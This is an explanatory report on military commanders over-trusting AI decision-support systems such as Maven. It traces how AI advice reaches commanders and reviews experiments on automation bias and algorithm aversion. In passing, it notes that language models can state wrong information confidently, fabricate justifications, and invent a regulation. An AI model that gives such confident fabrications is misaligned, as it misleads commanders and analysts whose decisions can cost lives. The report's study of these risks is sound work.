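# Over-trust in AI advice by military commanders

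## How AI advice reaches a commander, and when trust in it is unjustified

Military commanders over-trust an AI system when they act on its advice more readily than the evidence of its accuracy justifies. Researchers have studied the same habit since the 1990s in pilots, doctors and other people who work with automated aids. It now concerns armed forces because many give their commanders *decision-support systems*, software that supplies information, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person.

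The best known of these systems is the Maven Smart System, US military software from the data company Palantir that combines sensor and intelligence data and supports targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) names several others. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool sensor data from the battlefield. According to *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a study of what such systems can and cannot do, China's People's Liberation Army has asked developers for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions.

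Commanders can also reject good advice because a machine produced it. Distinguishing this mistake from over-trust requires knowing how the advice reached the commander and what anyone could have known about its accuracy at the time.

### What a staff does, and where AI enters its work

Commanders of large units rarely work from raw information. Their staff officers collect and analyse it, write estimates, recommend a decision, turn the decision into orders and supervise the units that carry them out. US Army staffs divide this work by field, and *Staff Positions* (2014) lists the usual sections: personnel, intelligence, operations and training, logistics, civil-military operations, signals and resource management. A commander may also form a planning team from across the sections for a particular operation. An article in War on the Rocks explains that such a team analyses the mission, develops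 *courses of action* (plans that the staff puts to the commander as options), compares them and makes recommendations.

So commanders depended on other people's filtering long before AI, and could check only a little of it. Software now does part of the filtering. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a traditional staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Both groups worked through mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff establishes what its orders require. Army researchers have gone further with COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts courses of action. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, they tried it at Fort Irwin in California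 and want to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

Some officers don't use AI to develop courses of action. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a training rotation in which the AI served as "a staff coach, not a staff commander". The plans officer never asked it for courses of action and instead worked them out at a map with the commander and the operations officer.

In June 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports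 that a department intelligence security official outside the programme called it a major challenge to keep track of how every agent performs. This is the view of one anonymous official, speaking about agents across the department. But without a record of an agent's performance, nobody can judge how much trust it deserves.

### One item's route through Maven

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir then became the main industry partner. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Maven's users work on a single map that draws on many feeds. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, had 179 feeds in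 2024.

Every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The war against Iran began between those dates, and a second official at the same conference said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps, which already used Maven for situation reports, opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Staffs elsewhere use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Some of the people who see Maven's targeting advice will know the system mainly from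 paperwork.

The route of a single item is easiest to follow for an image. A targeting officer in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps described the steps in 2023 in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. A satellite takes an optical or radar image. A computer-vision model searches it for classes of object such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and marks each find. CSIS explains that the user sees a yellow box round the object. The whole staff can see the detection at once. An imagery analyst accepts or rejects it, and that decision is also used to improve the model. The staff then check the find against three documents that the commander approved beforehand: a list of the targets most worth hitting, standards for how good the information must be, and a guide to which targets to attack and how. Finds that pass go into a part of Maven called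 Target Workbench, where they are given a priority and sent to the software that directs artillery or to an air operations centre.

Maven can also propose and rank the aircraft or guns for a strike, and users can compare the options by time, distance and fuel. The chain of command approves the request, a unit fires, and analysts examine the damage. Probasco (2024), who interviewed members of the corps and watched one of its exercises, describes this sequence in *Building the Tech Coalition*.

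Documents reach the commander by a less visible route. Staff upload reports to Maven and ask a language model, a program that produces text, about them. CSIS cites a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who says that such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. According to Terrill, officials told reporters that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need an eight-hour shift to read one day's pages. A sentence from a model's summary can therefore pass into an analyst's assessment, and then into the commander's briefing, without anyone having opened the original document.

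Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its figures cover targets, speed and staff, not errors. One can reasonably argue that judgement should improve because people have more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, says that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The time saved could go into closer scrutiny or into more targets. Army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour, which would give each person in a cell of 20 an average of 72 seconds per decision.

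### Commander, analyst and operator

Three people in this chain can over-trust the AI, and each sees its output in a different form. The *operator* runs the system and sees queues, alerts and ranked lists. The *analyst* prepares the advice and sees both the yellow box and the image underneath it. The *commander* decides, usually from a map or a briefing in which the detection already appears as a target. If the analyst accepted the box too quickly, the mistake reaches the commander as a colleague's professional judgement. The commander can then rely on the AI's error without having used the system, and with good reason to trust the person who passed it on.

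The commander's own judgement may also come early, as in the corps's procedure, where it enters through the target list and the standards before any satellite has passed over. Rozouvan reports in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, that parts of the process can now run automatically once a human operator approves a target, and that in trials a soldier on the ground gave approval by phone or tablet. The report is based on conversations with Palantir. This is still a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens, but the term doesn't specify who that person is or what they looked at.

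Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Identifying targets is an analyst's work, so the study did not test how a commander weighs three plans, each backed by a staff.

### Which outputs anyone can check

Some of Maven's outputs can be checked, at least in principle, because an object in an image either is a missile launcher or is not. Testers can run a model on images whose contents they know and count the mistakes, and XVIII Airborne Corps tests models in its exercises against common classes of equipment. The resulting score holds for conditions like those of the test. Probasco reports that soldiers in the corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings from above, which might not work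 on images of Russia or Germany if it was trained on images of Houston. A correct label also doesn't establish whether a strike would be lawful or wise.

Summaries and assessments of intelligence can be checked in part. A reader with the source documents can see whether a summary is faithful to them, but a bad summary may not look bad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. An assessment goes beyond the documents. If a brigade's movements are assessed to mean an attack within three days, rereading the documents cannot confirm this, and the commander has to decide before events show whether it is right.

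Recommended courses of action are the hardest to check. The staff can verify the distances, fuel and timings, but whether the plan would work depends on how the enemy responds. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which follows from well-understood laws and direct measurement. Part of the uncertainty about an enemy commander's next move is irreducible, just as watching a fair coin land thousands of times doesn't let anyone predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues also cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated. Experience afterwards is of limited help, because a commander who picks one plan out of three never learns how the other two would have gone.

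Feedback is therefore most common for detections and rarest for plans, where a mistake may do the most harm. A good record on detections is weak evidence that the plans are sound.

### Trust, reliance and their errors

*Trust* is a belief that the advice is good, while *reliance* is acting on the advice. An officer may doubt a recommendation and follow it anyway because there is no time to work out another, or believe it and hold back because the rules require a second source. Experimenters can observe reliance directly, but they generally have to ask participants about trust.

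Reliance is *unjustified* when a person acts on advice more readily than the evidence of its accuracy on that kind of task warrants, even if the advice turns out to be right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice in this way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors that result from it. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the system draws a yellow box around a fuel lorry and labels it "launcher", and the analyst accepts the label. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a launcher stands under netting, the system draws no box, and nobody searches the image. In severe cases, people side with the system against contrary evidence. The paper gives an example that did not involve AI, in which the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted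 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement based on figures from faulty accounting software.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's advice despite good reason to think it better than the alternative. *Calibrated trust* avoids both failings because it rises and falls with the system's real accuracy on the task at hand. It needs updating when the system changes. Anthropic's model Claude powered Maven's language tools when the Pentagon, during a contract dispute in 2026, required its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the requirement in court. An analyst who had learned where one model tends to go wrong would have to learn this again for its replacement.

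Any single piece of advice can end in one of four ways:

| | Commander follows it | Commander rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Lost benefit; algorithm aversion, if there was good reason to prefer the advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error | Error avoided, provided the commander's own answer is right |

An omission error belongs in the lower left cell if one counts the system's silence as advice that nothing is there.

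The cells record outcomes, but whether reliance is justified depends on the grounds a person had for it. An analyst who accepts fifty detections without checking them, from a model nobody has tested in that terrain, has relied on it without justification even if all fifty are correct. An officer who acts on a rare mistake by a system with a long and relevant record of accuracy has made an error, but had reasonable grounds for trusting the system. Neither a mistaken strike nor a run of successful ones is enough by itself to establish whether there was over-trust.

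### Better on average and still over-trusted

Suppose a headquarters faces 100 decisions, 90 routine and 10 unusual. On the routine decisions, the AI is right 95% of the time and the staff 85%. On the unusual ones, the AI is right 40% of the time and the staff 70%. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any adviser whose skill varies with the type of case.

| Whose answer the commander takes | Right answers, 90 routine cases | Right answers, 10 unusual cases | Total |
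|---|---|---|---|
| Always the AI's | 85.5 | 4 | 89.5 |
| Always the staff's | 76.5 | 7 | 83.5 |
| The AI's on routine cases, the staff's on unusual ones | 85.5 | 7 | 92.5 |

The AI gives six more right answers per hundred than the staff. A commander who had to choose one adviser for everything should therefore choose the AI, and refusing its help altogether would be algorithm aversion. But a commander who always follows the AI over-trusts it, because the staff could have supplied three right answers that the AI missed, all of them in unusual cases.

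Average accuracy also depends on the share of unusual cases. With these accuracy rates, the AI and the staff are each right 81.25% of the time when a quarter of the decisions are unusual. When half are unusual, the AI is right 67.5% of the time and the staff 77.5%. If an army measured its system in peacetime exercises and then met an enemy who behaved unexpectedly, the share of unusual decisions could rise above a quarter, and the AI would become less accurate than the staff without any change in the software.

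Choosing by type of case requires the commander to recognise the type. Each routine case handed to the staff loses a tenth of a right answer on average, while each unusual case handed over gains three tenths. A commander who spots all ten unusual cases but also mistakes 30 routine ones for unusual ends up with 89.5 right answers, the same as by relying blindly on the AI. General suspicion of the AI therefore doesn't solve the problem. The commander needs to know where it fails, and human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to that, because a case that looks easy to an experienced officer may be one of the ten unusual ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international scientific assessment of AI safety, described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count the objects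 in an image.

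## Do people weigh a machine's advice above a human adviser's?

A commander who doesn't know where an AI fails has to judge its advice by something else, perhaps just by the fact that it came from a machine. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer to an AI's targeting recommendations until their own judgement becomes a formality. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people the same advice, telling some that it comes from a machine and others that it comes from a person, and measuring which group changes its answers more.

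### How researchers measure advice-taking

In the usual experiment, a participant gives a first answer, receives advice labelled as an AI's or a person's, and then gives a final answer. Researchers assign the label at random, so a consistent difference in how far people shift their answers must come from the label.

If the answer is a choice between two options, researchers count the *switch rate*, the share of trials in which a person changes the first answer after receiving advice. If the answer is a number, they can calculate the *weight on advice*:

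weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an intelligence officer thinks there are 40 vehicles in an enemy depot. An adviser says 60, and the officer settles on 45. The weight given to the advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25, because the officer moved a quarter of the way toward the adviser's number. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it outright. If officers average 0.25 with a human adviser and 0.4 when the same number comes from an AI, they weigh the machine's advice more heavily.

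That alone wouldn't prove over-trust, because the AI may deserve the extra weight. If the officer's and the adviser's errors are independent and don't lean high or low, the most accurate mix of their estimates gives the advice a weight of s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the officer's errors and a is the typical size of the adviser's. An adviser as accurate as the officer deserves a weight of 0.5, and one whose errors are half as large deserves 0.8. By this standard, the officer at the depot gave too little weight to an equally accurate adviser, whether human or machine.

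The formula is undefined when the advice equals the person's first answer, because it would divide by zero. Switch rates have the same problem, but it is easier to miss because a person who already agreed with the advice is recorded as not switching, just like a person who dismissed contrary advice.

In *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation on human and automated advisers, Prahl (2018) sets two conditions for meaningful measurements of how people weigh advice. People must be free to reject the advice, and they must have something to lose if the advice is worse than their own judgement. Surveys of soldiers easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because a questionnaire can't put lives at stake.

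### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues carried out the most direct comparison of human and machine advisers with future officers as participants. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets earned a small course bonus for finishing, regardless of their accuracy.

Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or enemy by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. Cadets first did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

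After the first answer, the cadet usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers told the cadet that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions, or that the testing and training were still under way. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. These three variables, each with two values, made eight conditions. In the ninth, cadets learned that their team could not reach them, and they could not revise their answer.

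Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from an earlier survey that used the same task. That survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The comparison group was the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials, and the young members of the public in 11.6%. Cadets switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5% of trials) as with a human analyst (6.1%). The public's rates, 12.1% and 11.1%, were also too close to distinguish statistically. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables put overall switching about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the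 ratio between the groups is safer to rely on than either group's rate.

The two groups also differed on whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public, those who agreed led by 26.6 points. Yet the public did not follow the AI noticeably more than the human analyst. Many people apparently believe that machines are better in general but don't act on that belief when making a decision about an aircraft.

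In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful respondent could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and that algorithm aversion was common in both groups, at about the same rate.

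### What the West Point percentages count

The conclusion about automation bias is sounder than the one about aversion. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 trials out of 516, but 516 is roughly the number of all easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. In a separate analysis limited to wrong advice, which adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The gap between the groups remains, but the rates are about twice the headline figures.

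The aversion figures have a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly identifies an aircraft as an enemy, and keeps that answer when the AI agrees, seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

The size of the figures supports this reading. Chance made the advice right about half the time, which is some 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of those as aversion. Taken literally, cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. A likelier explanation is that most of them had the right answer already. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, and the public 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally accurate, the count changes a great deal:

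| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials counted as aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Of these, first answer probably right already | about 199 | about 414 |
| Correct advice actually rejected | about 30 (6%) | about 304 (19%) |

The last two rows are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit and the real ones did. Even so, aversion was probably much rarer than the paper reports, and there may be a real difference in the cadets' favour despite the near-identical percentages. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

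Practice scores also affect what counts as over-trust. On a choice between two options, 52% is barely better than tossing a coin. A person who can't do the task has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser, so some of the public's commission errors may have been justified reliance. A cadet who is right three times out of four needs less help. But the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it.

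The descriptions of testing were also made up. Chance decided every recommendation, so the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. The cadets responded sensibly to a false claim. A commander who is told that a system has passed its tests is in a similar position, and giving weight to such claims helps only if they are true.

The samples differ in more than military training. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools had spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task requires no knowledge of AI and that the average person's knowledge of it had probably changed little. Recognising an aircraft requires no such knowledge, but the experiment is about willingness to accept an AI's advice, which three years of using chatbots could have raised or lowered. The cadets were also at an American academy, while the comparison group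 came from nine countries. Horowitz, quoted in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), said that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The experiment could detect only commission errors. Respondents could revise their answers only after receiving a recommendation, so the researchers could not test whether people overlook things when a system gives none. Respondents also had to answer before seeing any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven can see the yellow box round an object from the start. People who have already formed an opinion may rely less on advice than they would at work.

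### Approving strikes and weighing lives

Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms no one. When the question is whether to approve a strike that may kill civilians, the best evidence suggests that soldiers prefer a human adviser to a machine.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. The security technologist Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract in August 2026 in *AI for Military Support*, on Schneier on Security.

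Shereshevsky's essay almost certainly describes the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists the three as leaders of a project that surveys military personnel on this comparison. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but the difference disappeared when they received more detail. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

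This result is strong evidence against the view that soldiers automatically rank the machine above the human. It doesn't establish whether they over-trust the machine, because it only compares their willingness to approve strikes on information from each source. If participants approved too many strikes on information from either source, and slightly more when it came from human officers, the comparison would show a preference for humans even though participants also relied on the AI too much. To detect that over-reliance, researchers need cases with a known right answer, as in the aircraft task.

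A preference for human officers isn't necessarily a mistake. It is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if participants had good reason to think the AI more accurate. Someone who hesitates to kill civilians on an unfamiliar system's recommendation may want more evidence, and the result on explanations fits that interpretation. According to a reader's summary of the paper beneath the post on Schneier on Security, the second experiment supplied three pieces of source data for each strike. With this data, participants could assess the target themselves and had less need to consider who had proposed it.

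An explanation might instead make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more accurate, in which case people would approve more wrong targets along with more right ones. A rise in approvals alone could not show which account is correct, but according to the paper's abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which favours the first.

Another experiment, on decisions involving civilian lives, found no preference for the human adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports on 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, who spent three months of a strategy course working with an assistant in simulated command-and-control exercises. The assistant, which gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats, was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

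At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war and chose among five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse. The assistant then recommended, in writing, minimising total deaths, which meant more civilian deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (48.8%) changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant (47.6%). Next, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. All 10 cadets who had changed their choice after the human's advice changed it again, as did 18 of the 20 who had changed it after the robot's.

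The two percentages are almost the same, but the groups are so small that the true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot rule out that some changed their minds merely because they were asked again. The dilemma also has no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures influence but cannot show whether the influence was excessive.

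The cadets' written comments on their choices are more informative. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," said one, and another found the robot "useful for intel" but not particularly trustworthy for advice. Of the cadets with a human assistant, one called him an idiot, but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. Prahl, following earlier research, lists ability, good intentions and shared values as the three qualities people look for in an adviser. The cadets credited the robot with some ability but doubted that it shared their values. Its advice still swayed them about as often as the human's did. An army that relied on its officers' stated trust in AI could badly misjudge how much the AI influences them.

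### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers are much closer than cadets to commanding a large unit, and the military will draw its generals and admirals from their ranks. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the group as a convenience sample, so it doesn't represent the armed forces as a whole.

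The survey was a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers describe something by a list of features, vary all the features at random, and calculate how much each one changes people's ratings on average. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a large war against an opponent of comparable strength, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused, the soldiers it saved and the rules that governed it.

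Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers trusted internationally regulated systems about 0.09 more than unregulated ones. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower for systems that caused the most deaths than for those that caused two or fewer. Whether China, France or Israel had also adopted the technology made no clear difference.

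These officers did not defer to advice simply because it came from a machine. Some leaned towards distrust, like the one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Taken at face value, that is algorithm aversion, because no evidence of accuracy would earn the officer's full trust.

But the survey does not show whether senior officers would rank an AI above a member of their staff, because none of the descriptions included a human adviser. It also recorded stated trust, which the cadets in the robot study showed to be an unreliable guide to behaviour. Finally, the descriptions gave the officers each technology's precision and casualties, whereas a commander considering a recommended course of action has neither figure.

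In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. Experiments with cadets may therefore overstate how much today's commanders trust AI, although some of those cadets will later become commanders.

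### When people favour the machine, and when they reject it

Psychologists call it *algorithm appreciation* when people give advice more weight because an algorithm produced it. Appreciation and its opposite, algorithm aversion, can both appear in a single experiment. In their full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser had extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. They suggest that people may regard even a half-tested algorithm as safer than a half-trained person, who is obviously liable to make mistakes.

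If the same holds in a headquarters, a commander could trust a new AI system more than a new lieutenant, even though neither has a track record. The effect was small, however. People switched in about 23% of all trials with advice, and a description of extensive testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points for either kind of adviser. Other influences were at least as strong. On harder rounds, switching rose by 3.5 points with the AI and 4.1 with the human, and people who had done well in practice switched less. Both findings suggest that people take more advice from either kind of adviser when they are uncertain. Switching to the AI's answer was also most common among people with a moderate background in AI.

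People can disregard an AI almost completely when they can see the situation for themselves. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 short films as the gunner of a remote weapon, and decided whether to shoot a stranger who appeared near friendly troops and might be carrying something such as a rifle or a camera. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

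Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led many to ignore them, and 81 people may be too few to detect a modest effect. But the design avoids one weakness of the West Point study, because the labels were on the screen before participants had formed an opinion. Unlike a commander looking at symbols on a map, these trainees had a clear view of the person they might shoot.

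Prahl's experiments, which had no military setting, found that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, especially when the automated adviser had replaced a human. If a headquarters replaces staff with AI, the remaining officers may be similarly unforgiving when the system fails.

Officers can react only to the AI failures they notice, and a false detection is easier to notice than a poor plan. Experience will therefore probably make them wary of the AI's detections, which they can check anyway, but will probably not change their trust in its plans much.

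High stakes protect against over-trust less reliably than the Israeli results might suggest. The cadets advised by a robot were choosing how many civilians would die, and half of them changed their answer on its advice. In experiments with simulated drone strikes, participants often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve a strike, and the alternative source of advice was human intelligence officers. Any of these differences could help explain the different results, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

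### How far "equal or superior" holds

"Equal" is a fair description of how cadets and young civilians treated machine and human advice on short, simple tasks. They gave way to a machine about as often as to a person, so the label "AI" had no special effect on them. The evidence for "superior" is much weaker. Many members of the public say they believe machine advice is superior, and people in nine countries favored the machine by a small margin when neither adviser had finished its testing. The Israeli military personnel favored the human source.

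Whether commanders weigh an AI's advice above a human adviser's is untested. No study has given experienced commanders the same course of action, attributed either to an AI or to the operations officer, and measured how much each version influenced them. The war-college survey suggests that automatic deference is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out heavy reliance on a system that officers believe to be precise and well regulated.

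A commander can over-trust an AI without preferring it to human advisers. In the invented headquarters described earlier, the staff did better than the AI in unusual cases, so a commander who gave the two equal weight in those cases would be over-trusting the AI. Preferring human advisers also does not protect a commander from an AI's mistake that is presented as an analyst's finding.

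## How everyday use of AI raises confidence and weakens checking

Most officers get to know AI outside war. It keeps their cars in lane, arranges their meetings and drafts their emails, usually well. By the time a commander has to weigh an AI's recommendation about an operation, he or she may already have a firm opinion of AI that comes from tasks where mistakes are cheap and easy to notice. The argument that this leads to over-trust has four steps:

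1. An officer uses AI for everyday tasks, and it performs well.
2. The officer forms a single belief about how good "AI" is, instead of a separate belief for each task.
3. The officer brings that belief to a military decision, although the good record comes from other tasks.
4. The officer then checks the AI's advice on that decision less than its accuracy there warrants.

A person's experience with AI on one task can affect how much they trust AI on another, which is called *carry-over*. Carry-over can also produce distrust. For example, an officer whose chatbot has invented a regulation may later ignore a well-tested model for detecting missile launchers.

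Everyday use could weaken checking without any carry-over. People may pay less attention as they get used to a system that seldom fails, and they may lose the skill to check work they no longer do themselves.

### What a good record establishes

Suppose an officer has sent 300 emails drafted by an AI and found no errors. If each email independently had a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that all 300 would be clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be lower still. The officer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

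The statistical *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n trials without an error. This limit is the rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no errors, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

An officer who sends ten emails a working day collects this record in six weeks, and has good reason to trust the AI with the next email. But the calculation assumes that the officer notices every error. If only one in three comes to light, the limit triples to about 3%. It also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. The 301st email does, but a recommendation about where to cross a river does not. For river crossings the officer has no trials at all, and the rule gives no limit. Even five plans that all worked in exercises would be compatible with an error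 rate of up to 45%. (The shortcut is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

The emails might still be some evidence that the AI system plans well, if systems that write well also tend to plan well. But the officer would need to know how closely the two abilities are correlated in military work, and couldn't learn that from any number of emails.

People also learn from everyday tasks how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose 1% of the AI's emails contain an error that takes 20 minutes to fix, and reading an email closely takes one minute. Checking 100 emails takes 100 minutes and saves 20, so skipping the checks is sensible. The same habit is reckless with an artillery fire plan, where a single error could kill people.

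### The carry-over experiment

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another. They recruited 240 American adults online, with an average age of 42. Each participant worked with the same simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance and fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each.

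Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to get the next answer right. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and gave a new estimate.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task tended to rate it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If one person finished a task thinking the AI was 90% accurate and another thought it was 50% accurate, their estimates at the start of the next task would differ by about 12 to 17 points, before either had seen the AI do that task.

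The experiment by Biswas and colleagues shows that people carry beliefs about an AI assistant from one task to an unrelated one, but it does not show that they do so too much. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because their standard is a complete reset between unrelated tasks. That standard is too strict, because participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and its success at one task was at least weak evidence of its general quality.

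Personality could also explain part of the result, since an optimist would rate the AI highly at the end of one task and again at the start of the next. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. But personality can't explain everything, because the order of the tasks was random. When the researchers left participants' own beliefs out of the calculation, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted the starting belief on the next one.

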